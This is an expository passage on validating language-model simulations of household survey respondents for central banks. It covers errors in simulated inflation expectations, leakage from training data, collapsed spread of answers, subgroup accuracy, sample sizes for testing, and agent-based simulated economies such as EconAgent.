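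| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 200 in each group | 1990 to 2023 | Level, and the effects of three messages from 2018 to 2023 |
| Zarifhonarvar | Seven, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7,580 | 2025 | Level, and message effects from a different sample in 2019 |
| Utama and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | 180 a quarter | 2018 to mid-2025 | Level only, on a chart |

### An inflation surge the model had not seen

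The Bank of England study has the cleanest design. Anesti and colleagues mainly used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, whose training data stop in September 2021. UK inflation surged after that, peaking in October 2022, so the model could not have read about the surge or about what households said during it. Its answers had to come from the prices in the prompt and from what it had learned about earlier periods. The simulated households of February 2023 put inflation over the past year at 10.8% when the prompt included prices and at 3.2% when it did not.

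The February 2023 survey was the main test. These are the average answers:

| | Real households | Simulated, temperature 1.5 | Simulated, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the past year | 8.6% | 9.4% | 10.8% |
| Expected in one year | 5.1% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| Expected in two years | 3.8% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| Expected in five years | 3.9% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

At the higher temperature, the simulation came within a percentage point of people's view of current inflation. It came even closer to the official rate of 9.2%, but that doesn't help a bank that wants to know what households believe. The average also improved partly because a minority of simulated households answered that prices had fallen, even though their prompts included steep price rises.

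The errors at longer horizons are more worrying. Real households expected inflation to fall below 4% within two years, while simulated ones expected it to stay above 5% for five years. A central bank that relied on the simulation could have concluded that the public no longer believed in its 2% target, and raised interest rates more than necessary. Even the one-year figure is one point too high, which is five times the 0.2-point tolerance in the earlier example on planned spending.

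The match also holds only for averages. The correlation between real respondents' answers and those of the personas copied from them was between −0.01 and 0.07, so the simulation provided almost no information about individuals.

Other studies found errors in the opposite direction. For the United States, Wu and colleagues compared median expectations quarter by quarter and fitted this line:

simulated expectation = 1.05 × real expectation − 0.86

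The line gives 2.3% when real households expect 3%, and 5.4% when they expect 6%. In Zarifhonarvar's study, the average one-year expectation ranged from 2.0% with GPT-4.1 to 4.0% with GPT-4o mini, although both models come from OpenAI, compared with a median of 3.6% in the real survey of April 2025. Because the error differs between models, a team can't apply a correction from another study to its own model.

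Utama and colleagues compared levels only by plotting them and did not report the size of the error. Their chart shows that real Indonesian households' expectations varied more in 2018 and 2019 than the simulated ones.

### Which households expect more

Anesti and colleagues also estimated how perceived inflation differed between groups, holding other characteristics constant. They compared the results with official estimates of the inflation each group experienced. The table shows some of the gaps for February 2023, in percentage points, with the simulation at temperature 0.

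| | Real households | Simulated households | Official estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over £45,000, compared with under £10,000 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Owners with a mortgage, compared with council tenants | −0.1 | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| Aged 55 to 64, compared with 16 to 24 | +5.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Women, compared with men | 0.0 | +0.7 | Not available |

The simulated gaps for income and housing have the right sign, but they are closer to the official estimates than to people's answers. The simulation altogether missed the largest gap, which was between age groups. People aged 55 to 64 put inflation five points higher than the youngest adults did, perhaps because they remembered earlier periods of high inflation. Specifying a persona's age in the prompt did not reproduce this effect.

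The simulation also produced a gap between women and men that the real survey did not show in that round. Surveys in most countries have found that women report higher inflation, so the model may have been repeating a general pattern from its training data. The simulation did better on inflation expectations for the year ahead. In the real survey, the highest earners expected inflation to be 1.2 points lower than the lowest earners did, and in the simulation the difference was 0.8 points.

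Which income group has higher inflation expectations can depend on the model. In Zarifhonarvar's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet personas with incomes under $50,000 expected inflation of 3.9% on average, compared with 3.2% for those with incomes over $100,000. Human surveys also find higher expectations among people with lower incomes. The corresponding averages were 2.1% and 1.9% for GPT-4.1, but the order was reversed for Llama 3, at 2.6% and 2.8%.

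### Which prices drive the answers

The Bank of England researchers used Shapley values to measure how much each price in the prompt contributed to the answer. Suppose a model's answer is 0% when all price rises are zero, 2% when only energy prices rise, 6% when only food prices rise and 10% when both do. Energy adds 2 points if it rises first and 4 if it rises after food, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. Food adds 6 or 8, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the full 10 points, and neither depends on which price changes first.

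The next table compares the Shapley values for February 2023 with each item's contribution to official inflation, which is the price rise in the prompt multiplied by the item's weight in the index.

| | Points added to the simulated answer | Points added to official inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Energy | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Everything else | 1.8 | 3.9 |

The paper gives the Shapley values' total as 11.7, but they add up to 10.7, which is close to the average answer of 10.8.

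Food inflation had far too much influence on the model's answers. People also give food too much weight, and Anesti and colleagues count this similarity in the model's favour, but the model overweights it more. In past surveys, a one-point rise in food and restaurant inflation raised people's perceived inflation by about 0.3 points, roughly twice what its weight in the index would justify. The same rise increased the model's answer by about 0.7 points, four times what the weight would justify.

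The method also showed that the effects of different prices interact. Raising energy inflation while other prices rose at their historical average rates added only 1.7 points to the answer. Energy's Shapley value is higher because energy inflation had a larger effect when food prices were also rising fast.

Some of the model's reactions made no economic sense. It hardly responded to inflation in "everything else" between 0% and 2%, then responded almost exactly in proportion above 2%. The historical average for that item is 1.7%, so in normal times the model would hardly respond to most of the consumer basket. At very high rates of food inflation, its answers stopped rising consistently. The researchers conclude that it had no coherent model of consumer prices. A bank could not safely use it to estimate how perceptions would change if food inflation slowed from 17% to 12%, even though its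 average answer at 17% was tolerable.

### How far a message moves expectations

The best human benchmark for reactions to messages is the experiment by Weber and colleagues that Wu and colleagues reproduced. In each wave, households gave their inflation expectations, received either one piece of information or none, and then answered again. The information was the latest inflation rate, the Federal Reserve's 2% target or the Federal Reserve's inflation forecast.

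Both teams measured how much a message loosened the link between a household's first and second answers. Suppose that, without a message, households whose first answer was one point higher give a second answer that is 0.8 points higher. With the message, the difference shrinks to 0.4. The measure, called the scaled slope, is:

(slope with the message − slope without it) / slope without it = (0.4 − 0.8) / 0.8 = −0.5

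A scaled slope of −1 means households dropped their earlier view completely, and 0 means the message changed nothing. Messages had large effects on real households when inflation was low and much smaller ones when it was high, probably because people were already paying attention. The simulation reproduced this pattern. Across all messages, the correlation between the scaled slope and inflation was 0.79 for simulated households and 0.57 for real ones.

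A direct comparison of the simulated and human effects is less encouraging.

| Message | Waves | Correlation with human effects, GPT-4.1 | Same, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest inflation rate | 10 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Fed target | 7 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Fed forecast | 6 | −0.24 | −0.44 |
| All together | 23 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The samples are small. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 with six waves, 0.75 with seven, 0.63 with ten and 0.41 with 23. None of the correlations in the table exceeds its threshold. Wu and colleagues attribute the negative result for the Fed forecast to noise in the human survey. With only six waves, that result could easily be due to chance, and the positive results could be too.

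Correlation also does not measure whether the simulated effects are the right size, since it would still be 1 if every simulated effect were half as large as the human one. The paper does not report a typical error, but the scales on its charts run from −1 to −0.2 for people and from −0.6 to 0.6 for the simulation. This suggests that real households reacted more strongly, and that some messages made simulated households stick more closely to their first answers.

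When the researchers extended the simulation back to 1990, its inflation expectations had a correlation of 0.84 with those in the University of Michigan's household survey. They had no matching human experiment for the effects of messages before 2018, so they could only check whether the simulated effects still weakened as inflation rose. The correlation between inflation and the effect was 0.61 for messages about the latest inflation rate, 0.76 for the Fed's forecast (available from 2015) and 0.18 for its target (announced in 2012). These results make the extension plausible, but a central bank should treat the simulated reactions for a year such as 1995 only as predictions of how people would have reacted.

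Zarifhonarvar's experiment included a placebo message about the US population, which should not have affected expected inflation. Relative to the control group, the placebo raised GPT-4.1's one-year expectation by only 0.08 points but lowered Llama 3's by 0.75. The full set of official inflation forecasts lowered Llama 3's expectation by 0.76, so there is no good reason to attribute that drop to the content of the forecasts.

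The same study shows how an error in the level can spoil the estimated effect of a message. Current inflation together with a one-year forecast raised GPT-4.1's expectation by 0.49 points and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 0.62. The models had started from different places, 2.0% and 3.5%. In a simple model of learning:

change in expectation = weight on the message × (figure in the message − starting expectation)

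If the message contains a figure of 3% and the weight is 0.6, a household that starts at 2.0% moves up by 0.6 points and one that starts at 3.5% moves down by 0.3. Simulated households could therefore give a message the same weight as real people do and still move in the wrong direction because they start from different expectations. A team can reduce this problem by including each real respondent's first answer in the persona.

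The models probably put too much weight on the published forecast. Zarifhonarvar calculates that lowering a published inflation forecast by half a point would lower expectations by 0.41 to 0.50 points, depending on the model. That is a weight of 0.8 to 1, compared with earlier estimates of 0.1 to 0.4 for professional forecasters. In the 2019 human experiment, people reacted much more to mortgage rates than the models did, though the comparison is rough because that experiment used a different panel.

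Zarifhonarvar also tested 18 central bank messages on GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, but did not compare their responses with people's. A bank that wanted to lower one-year expectations would choose a firm commitment to fight inflation if it used GPT-4.1, and a conditional promise to support growth if it used Llama 3. At least one of these choices must be wrong, and the bank could find out which only by testing the messages on people.

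The Indonesian study has no human comparison for messages either. When Utama and colleagues used GPT, a full account of the central bank's policy lowered expectations by 1.32 points relative to the control group. A message giving the current inflation rate lowered them by 1.05, the inflation target by 0.98, the policy rate by 0.51 and a summary of the news by 0.44. With Gemini, the largest effect was 0.79, and the news summary had practically no effect. The 0.79 is the effect of the full account in the text and one table, but of the inflation target in another table.

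The researchers consider the two sets of results consistent, but a bank planning a campaign would expect a much smaller benefit based on one than on the other. If the example answer of 4.5% in the prompt raised the initial answers, it also inflated the apparent benefit of messages that lowered them.

### Leakage

Leakage, where a model's training data already contain the answers, is a particular problem for inflation expectations because the surveys, inflation figures and research papers are all public. GPT-4.1's training data run to June 2024, so they cover every wave of the American experiment. They may include published survey averages, and they certainly include what happened to inflation afterwards.

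A model with information about how an episode ended is a bad substitute for households living through it. In February 2023, UK households expected inflation to be 5.1% a year later, but it was 3.8%. A model with the later figure could answer 3.8%, which would be a better forecast but would misrepresent the households, whose wage demands and spending depended on what they believed at the time. A central bank's forecast would also add little to the information the model already had, so the model's response would be a poor test of whether the forecast reassured households.

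Instructing the model to ignore later events, as Wu and colleagues did, helps, but it is hard to verify that the model complies. In their check, 5% of the simulated Americans of August 2008 said they knew that Lehman Brothers had declared bankruptcy. Nobody could have known this in August, because the bankruptcy happened on 15 September, though the researchers suggest that earlier news coverage explains such answers.

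Subtler hindsight is harder to detect. In late 2022, 68% of the simulated households' explanations described inflation as returning to normal, and over the following year it fell from 7.8% to 3.2%. Sensible reasoning and hindsight would both produce such explanations.

The most reliable test uses data from after the knowledge cutoff. Some periods are harder to predict than others, so the validator should compare the simulation with a no-change baseline in both periods:

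leakage ratio = (simulation's error / baseline's error, after the cutoff) / (the same, before the cutoff)

If the simulation has 60% of the baseline's error before the cutoff and 90% after it, the ratio is 1.5, and leakage is a likely reason. *HouseholdBench* found no such decline in performance across its broader set of tasks, but one may have occurred for inflation expectations. When households' actual expectation is 3.6%, the line fitted to data from before GPT-4.1's cutoff implies an answer about 0.7 points too low. In Zarifhonarvar's comparison for April 2025, which was after the cutoff, the same model's answer was 1.6 points too low. The prompts and averages differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

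A company's stated training cutoff may also be misleading. Anesti and colleagues asked a series of OpenAI models about UK inflation without giving them any prices. The average answer rose by about three percentage points for each year later a model was released, even among models with the same stated cutoff of September 2021. The researchers suspect that later training on user feedback brought in newer information. Here leakage pushed answers up because people were still talking about the cost of living after inflation had fallen. Any team can repeat this check in an hour by removing the facts from its prompt and seeing whether the answers stay near the average from before the cutoff.

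A validator who has no later data can disguise the date by removing the year and place names from the prompt and changing the figures slightly. The figures need changing because food inflation of 17% alongside energy inflation of 88% would identify Britain in early 2023 to any model trained on text about it. If small changes to the figures produce large changes in the answers, the model was probably drawing on its training data about that episode. The disguise makes the test less realistic, since real households know what country they live in and what has been in the news.

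Invented scenarios avoid the problem of recognition because neither people nor the model can look up the answer. The validator describes a combination of price changes that has never occurred, such as food up 12% and energy down 20%, and asks both how they would expect inflation to develop. Because the situation is hypothetical, the test is better at measuring how people reason about inflation than how they would feel during it.

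### The optimists' case

Wu and colleagues regard simulated surveys as a credible complement to human ones. Their main evidence is that the simulation reproduced the central finding of a major experiment, and did so again with GPT-5 and with a new set of personas. They also argue that it gave clearer results than the human survey, because the same personas appeared in every group and nobody dropped out. The effect of a simulated message about past inflation halved within three months and was no longer detectable after six, which matches human studies.

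The simulation's clearer pattern may be a fault, though. The human survey was so large that sampling error is unlikely to explain most of its irregularity. If real reactions to messages vary for reasons that economists do not yet understand, a simulation that follows inflation more neatly than people do is less realistic. The match on fading effects is also weak evidence, because one of the matching human studies appeared in 2023, before the model's cutoff, so the model may have learned the pattern from it.

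Models keep improving, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's failures may be a poor guide to current ones. Its excessive long-run expectations may have come partly from a lack of information, since real households had heard about the war in Ukraine and the Bank of England's response, and the prompt mentioned neither. But newer models cannot repeat the test, because their training data also covers the inflation surge. Anesti and colleagues tried six open-weight models with suitable training data, and all of them had trouble following the instructions. One, built to exclude data from after 2021, sometimes chose answers that were not on the list.

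Zarifhonarvar argues more modestly that simulated households are a cheap way to try out messages and generate hypotheses before a human survey. This is reasonable if a placebo message has no effect, several models rank the messages similarly, and people still make the final choice.

A central bank with its own household survey can test the larger claims without waiting for a better archive of old models. Before each new round, it can run the current model, record the predicted averages and group differences, and compare them with the real answers when they arrive. If it also shows a message to a random half of the respondents, it can measure the message's effect on people and use that as a benchmark, since the result could not have been in any model's training data.

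## Testing the spread of answers and the accuracy for subgroups

A rise in interest rates hurts some households badly and others hardly at all. Its effect on total spending depends on how many households have large debts, how many have little spare cash and how many expect high inflation. An average doesn't show any of this, so a validator also has to test whether simulated answers vary as much as people's do and whether they are accurate for particular groups.

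Suppose a central bank raises its rate by two percentage points and mortgage rates rise by the same amount. In each of two populations of 100 households, the average debt is £60,000, and every household has £150 a month left after its usual spending.

| | No household far from the average | A few households with large debts |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | All 100 owe £60,000 | 80 owe nothing, 20 owe £300,000 |
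| Extra interest for each borrower | £100 a month | £500 a month |
| Spending cut by each borrower | None | £350 a month |
| Fall in total spending | None | £7,000 a month |

In the first population, every household can pay the extra interest out of its spare £150. In the second, 20 households use up their spare cash and have to cut back. The average debt is not enough to predict the total fall in spending, because households cut back only when their spare cash is gone. It would be enough if they always cut spending in proportion to their extra interest. A simulation in which every household reported a debt near £60,000 would miss the whole fall in spending.

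Expected inflation can work the same way. If 90 households expect 2% and ten expect 12%, the average is 3%. Suppose households buy a car early only if they expect more than 5%. Ten households would then do so, but none would if all 100 expected 3%.

### Averages that match while the spread collapses

In a 2024 study, Bisbee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer as each of 7,530 real respondents to an American election survey, rating parties and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were fairly close to people's, but the simulated answers varied much less. The standard deviation of the gap between ratings of one's own party and the other party was 16.1 in the simulation and 31.4 among people. A researcher who used the simulated figures to plan a human survey would think 33 people were enough to detect a change in that gap since 2012, but would need about 300 based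 on the human figures.

The same thing happens with the surveys that central banks use. Towards Data Science's *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (2026) summarises *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?*, a working paper by the same writer and Ami Dalloul. The paper compared five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the New York Fed's survey, the University of Michigan's and a survey of professional forecasters. For 2020, the median simulated household and the median real one both expected inflation of about 3%. But 95% of the answers from a Llama 3 model fell within a range two percentage points wide, while people's answers ran from about −25% to 27%.

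The difference goes well beyond those extreme human answers, some of which are probably mistakes that a central bank might not want to reproduce. In the human surveys, between 44% and 70% of respondents gave answers more than three points away from the most common one, compared with practically none of the simulated respondents. More detailed personas did not help, nor did instructions to ignore later events or to avoid looking up statistics. The researchers think the models were recalling official figures, which are the same for every persona.

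They therefore used a technique called unlearning to try to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, forget those figures. Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. Their first method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on monthly inflation figures and published survey averages, while lowering it on other data so that the model keeps its general abilities. The second, negative preference optimisation, treats the official figures as bad answers and makes the model less likely to produce them, but limits the size of the penalty.

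Before unlearning, 92% of the model's answers matched the most common answer exactly, and none was more than three points away from it. After gradient ascent, 24% matched and 43% were more than three points away, close to the 44% in the New York Fed's survey. The second method did about as well, with 37% matching and 43% more than three points away.

To test both methods on central bank messages, the researchers gave 30,000 personas the information that real Americans had received in a published experiment. Every message had practically the same effect with the second method, as it did with the original model. With gradient ascent, the messages about past inflation and Federal Reserve policy lowered expectations by roughly as much as they had among people, at least in the largest subgroup, which made up 80% of the simulated households. Even this version got the differences between groups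 wrong. Simulated graduates and the highest earners had the highest inflation expectations, the reverse of the pattern among people.

A realistic spread of answers is only weak evidence that a simulation is realistic, because adding random numbers also widens a distribution, and raising the model's temperature has a similar effect. Anesti and colleagues matched the overall distribution of UK answers quite well by tuning the temperature, but their simulation made the wrong households pessimistic.

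Collapse does not seem inevitable in language models either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained four models on people's answers to three surveys. Training could leave the answers too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the survey, but with enough human data all four models came close to the human level of variety. Like most methods for correcting a simulation, this one needs many human answers.

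### Too alike within groups, too different between them

Suppose 55% of tenants and 45% of homeowners support a policy. If a model gives each persona the most likely answer for its group, all the simulated tenants will support the policy and all the simulated homeowners will oppose it. The disagreement within each group disappears, and the 10-point gap between the groups becomes a 100-point gap. If the true figures were 80% and 60%, every persona would support the policy and the 20-point gap would disappear.

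The overall variance cannot reveal this, because it is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

In the next example, the two groups are the same size and the answers within each follow a bell curve.

| | Real households | Simulated households |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants' average expected inflation | 6% | 9.5% |
| Owners' average expected inflation | 5% | 1.5% |
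| Standard deviation within each group | 4 points | 0.5 points |
| Overall average | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Total variance | 16 + 0.25 = 16.25 | 0.25 + 16 = 16.25 |
| Tenants expecting more than 8% | 31% | Nearly 100% |
| Owners expecting more than 8% | 23% | 0% |

A central bank that relied on this simulation would try to reassure only tenants and would miss over 40% of the households that expect high inflation.

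*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found both failures in digital twins, which are simulated respondents built from the profiles of particular people. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to another chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. One would expect both patterns if the model gave each twin the most likely answer for its group.

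*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and compressed them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This is a serious weakness for a central bank, because households with low incomes or no work are often the ones short of cash.

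Bisbee and colleagues also found errors in how the simulated ratings varied with traits such as age, income and ideology. They found that 48% of the estimates from the simulated data differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

Two companies that make money from surveys of real people have run similar tests. The first, Prolific, surveyed 996 Americans and then simulated them. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating individuals from demographic personas roughly tripled the error in the distribution of answers, compared with asking the model how the whole population would answer. Adding transcripts of interviews with the real people halved the loss of variety, but the simulation still did worse than asking about the whole population. Asking each persona for the probability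 of every answer, instead of one choice, cut the error by 35% to 48%, which supports the idea that forcing a single answer causes much of the error.

The other company, Verasight, asked for probabilities from the start in a test it published in June 2026, and had the opposite failure. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 16 political questions as 1,000 personas built from census records. The average error was 6.6 percentage points for the whole population, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because the answers within each party were too evenly split.

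The personas may be partly responsible. Census records do not include politics, so Morris and colleagues used separate statistical models to predict each persona's party, ideology and past vote. This could have produced too many Democrats who had voted for Donald Trump, which would make the two parties' answers more similar. A central bank that adds predicted debts and savings to census records could create the same problem, for example by giving large mortgages to households with incomes too low to qualify for them.

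Both companies have an interest in finding that simulations fail, but their results broadly agree with the academic ones. Elections also provide a benchmark that no survey company controls. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the typical error in the winning margin across 14 races was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for averages of real polls.

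Richer personas have so far produced only small gains. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers 19 studies of digital twins, each built from one person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a twin and the real person was 0.20, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without personal information.

### Measuring spread and subgroup error

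The simplest measure of spread is the variance ratio, which is the variance of the simulated answers divided by the variance of the human answers. For the party ratings, it is (16.1 / 31.4)², or 0.26. A validator should calculate the ratio within each group as well as overall. In the tenants and owners example, the overall ratio is a perfect 1, but the ratio within groups is 0.016.

Variance has no clear meaning for answers such as "rent", "own" and "live with family". *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* instead uses the collision probability, the chance that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer. If people split 50%, 30% and 20%, the collision probability is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. If the simulated answers split 90%, 5% and 5%, it is about 0.82. The simulated households then agree with one another 2.1 times as often as people do, which is far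 too often.

To compare whole distributions of numbers, a validator can line up equal numbers of simulated and real answers from lowest to highest and average the gaps between them:

distance = average of |*k*th lowest simulated answer − *k*th lowest real answer|

The Wasserstein distance between two equally sized groups is the average gap between their answers when each group is sorted from lowest to highest. Suppose nine real households expect 2% inflation and one expects 12%, while all ten simulated households expect 3%. Nine of the gaps are one percentage point and the tenth is nine points, so the distance is 1.8 points even though the averages are equal. The validator should also report the share of households beyond a threshold that matters to the policy, such as expected inflation above 5%.

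For subgroups, Ratto's study offers a demanding baseline, which is to give every group the survey's overall average. The models did worse than this. A validator can express the comparison as a ratio:

group error ratio = sum of |simulated group average − real group average| / sum of |real overall average − real group average|

For the tenants and owners, the ratio is (3.5 + 3.5) / (0.5 + 0.5), or 7, so the simulation with personas had seven times the baseline's error. The baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the true overall average, which the simulation has to estimate. If the simulation's estimates are too high for every group, the validator should subtract the shared error and recalculate the ratio to see whether the pattern across groups is also wrong.

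Even a second human survey would not match the first exactly. Morris and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people from a pool of about 15,000 real respondents and measuring how much each sample's answers differed from the whole pool's. The average difference is the "sampling floor". Only an error clearly above this floor counts against the simulation, and small subgroups need their own, higher floors.

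Running the simulation twice cannot replace this comparison. The research blog *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study of 21 synthetic datasets about plant-based meat. The simulations became good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing people's. A collapsed simulation easily passes a repeatability test because it gives nearly the same answers every time.

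### How many people to ask in each group

Simulated answers are cheap, so a validator can collect enough to make their random error negligible. The human sample then determines how small an error the test can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an error of size *d* in a share *p*, using the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

*n* = 7.84 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Most surveys need more people than this because they interview some groups more heavily and then reweight the answers. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points for a January survey of 8,512 people, compared with about 1.1 for a simple random sample of that size. The survey would need about 1.7 times as many people to match the simple sample's precision. The table assumes a true share of 50%, which requires the largest sample.

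| Error to detect | People per group, simple random sample | People per group, weighted survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | 330 |
| 5 points | 780 | 1,330 |
| 3 points | 2,180 | 3,700 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 8,300 |

To test the gap between two groups of equal size, the validator needs twice as many people in each group as for testing one group alone, because the human figures for both groups are uncertain.

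These numbers are large for a central bank. The New York Fed's panel has about 1,250 household heads, so a group that makes up a quarter of it has around 310 members. That is enough to detect an error of about 8 points, or about 10 after weighting. A collapsed spread takes far fewer people to detect. If 5% of people expect inflation above 10% and no simulated household does, a random sample of 60 people has a 95% chance of including at least one person with that expectation, which is enough to reveal the problem.

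Testing many groups creates false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% significance level, one will fail on average even if the simulation is perfect. The team should name a few groups in advance and choose them to suit the policy being simulated. For a rate rise, these would include households with large variable-rate mortgages and households with almost no savings. The usual divisions by age, sex and education do not identify these groups. If one household in 20 has a large variable-rate mortgage, a panel of 1,250 contains only about 60 of them, too few to detect an error smaller than 18 points. The team would have to recruit more.

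## Testing simulations of a whole economy

To study a tax reform or a change in interest rates, some researchers put simulated households into an artificial economy. Unlike a household simulated on its own, which has no effect on prices or anyone else's income, these households make decisions that change prices and wages, and the new figures appear in their next prompts. A validator has to test the economy as well as the households, because an error in one month affects the information households receive in the next.

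### One month in a simulated economy

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) ran one of the first such economies for 20 simulated years, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate the answers of all 100 people in it. One prompt describes Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York. It gives his expected pay for the month ($84,144.58), his savings, his taxes, last month's spending, the price of essential goods and the interest rate. The model returns his willingness to work and the share of his savings and income to spend on essential goods, each as a number between 0 and 1.

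An ordinary program does the rest:

1. It decides at random who works, using each person's willingness as the probability.
2. It pays the workers and adds 168 units of goods to the stock for each of them, one for every hour of work. It taxes their pay at the US federal rates of 2018 and divides the revenue equally among all 100 people.
3. It compares the demand for goods with the stock, then adjusts wages and prices.
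4. Once a year, it sets the interest rate.

The third step uses this formula:

imbalance = (demand − stock) / the larger of the two

If people want 1,000 units and the stock is 800, the imbalance is 0.2. The price then rises by a random amount of up to a tenth of that, or 2%, and wages rise by up to 1%. The interest rate follows a version of the Taylor rule, a standard description of how central banks behave:

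interest rate = 3% + 0.5 × (inflation − 2%) + 0.5 × (4% − unemployment)

The rate cannot fall below zero. The new figures go into the next month's prompts. Every quarter, the model writes a reflection on the economy to guide later decisions.

The language model makes only two decisions, and the researchers wrote all the other rules. The simulated economy has no firms, so nobody can lose a job. The program counts people as unemployed if they don't work in a given month, even though everyone has a job offer. Official statistics count people who want a job and cannot find one, so a realistic unemployment rate in this economy may be a coincidence.

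### What the researchers checked against real data

Later projects differ in purpose, scale and method. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used simulated workers to design income taxes. *S²-MAS*, the University of Hong Kong's simulation of household finances, has a library of 500 million personas. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) trained its simulated households to imitate recorded choices instead of using a language model for them.

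| | Compared with real data | Not compared with real data |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The range of inflation and unemployment, two well-known economic patterns, and the rise in unemployment in 2020 | Any household's decisions, or the size of any policy's effect |
| Karten and colleagues | The distribution of earnings, which the researchers had fitted to census data | How people change their working hours when taxes change |
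| *S²-MAS* | Answers to financial survey questions, and a year's spending by 1,060 households | The response of 12 million simulated households to larger credit limits |
| Mi and colleagues | Household choices, and national output, consumption and capital | The effects of government borrowing, which they compared with a theoretical model |

In the tax simulation, 100 workers choose their weekly hours, and a language model acting as the government proposes new tax rates after seeing the results. Karten and colleagues report that the model's rates raised social welfare by 93% compared with actual US rates, while a conventional search for better rates raised it by 114%. Both figures depend on a satisfaction formula the researchers wrote. The workers' prompts also include hints, such as that working less had lowered their score and they should work more. Their choices are therefore weak evidence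 of how people respond to taxes.

The welfare measure is also flawed, because it can rise when a worker becomes worse off. It divides each worker's satisfaction score by their pre-tax income to give poorer people more weight. Suppose a worker earns 100 and has a score of 50, which adds 0.5 to welfare. A tax rise then leads the worker to halve their hours, which cuts their income to 50. If their score falls to 40, their contribution to welfare rises to 40 / 50, or 0.8.

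*S²-MAS* is the largest of these systems, but its main experiment does not simulate a whole economy, because one household's purchase never becomes another's income and prices do not respond. Each of 12 million simulated households decided whether to borrow for a large purchase. Raising both the purchase price and the credit limit from 20,000 to 30,000 yuan increased average spending over twelve months by 2,887 yuan and the share of households in default by 1.7 percentage points. All 2.4 million households with a decision maker aged 65 or over declined the purchase at both amounts. The researchers recommend checking this result against real behaviour before using it to forecast demand.

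YN-mini, the small model behind the 12-million-household experiment, and a larger model, YN-master-9B, were tested on a real policy, China's income tax cut of October 2018. YN-mini had 38% more error than the no-change baseline. YN-master-9B had 2% less error than the baseline, although its spending predictions were 19.7% too low on average. Eight months of its forecast for the year came directly from earlier spending data. If that part was accurate, its forecast for the four months it simulated was about 39% too low.

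The models were worse at predicting the effects of the tax cut. The cut gave the average household 221 yuan by December. YN-master-9B predicted that households would respond by spending 904 yuan less, and YN-mini predicted that they would spend 2,006 yuan less. YN-Lite-4B predicted an increase of 503 yuan, more than twice the value of the cut. A ministry that chose the model with the lowest forecasting error would have got the direction of the policy's effect wrong.

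Mi and colleagues' forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of actual US output, consumption and capital. US output grew by only about 2.8% that year, so even a forecast of no growth would have been wrong by less than 3%. The model was less accurate at sudden turning points, such as the start of the pandemic. Language models that forecast official statistics have a similar weakness. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), four models erred in the same direction on sharp reversals, and all four predicted the wrong sign for a change in industrial production.

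### How a small bias grows

Consider a simple economy in which next month's income equals 10 of government spending plus whatever households spend this month:

income next month = 10 + spending share × income this month

If real households spend 90% of their income, an income of 100 stays at 100. Suppose simulated households spend 92% instead. That two-point difference is the smallest step that the answer format in *EconAgent* allows.

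| Month | Real income | Simulated income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 102.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 103.8 |
| 3 | 100 | 105.5 |
| 12 | 100 | 115.8 |
| 24 | 100 | 121.6 |
| Eventually | 100 | 125.0 |

The error follows its own recursion:

error next month = *k* × error this month + new error

Here the new error is 2 each month, and *k*, the share of the old error that carries over, is 0.92. The total error approaches 2 / (1 − 0.92), or 25. The total would stay at 2 if no error carried over, and would grow by 2 every month without limit if all of it did.

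Comparing simulations run with and without the policy does not remove this bias. Raising monthly government spending by 1 eventually raises actual income by 10 and simulated income by 12.5, so the simulation still overstates the effect by 25%.

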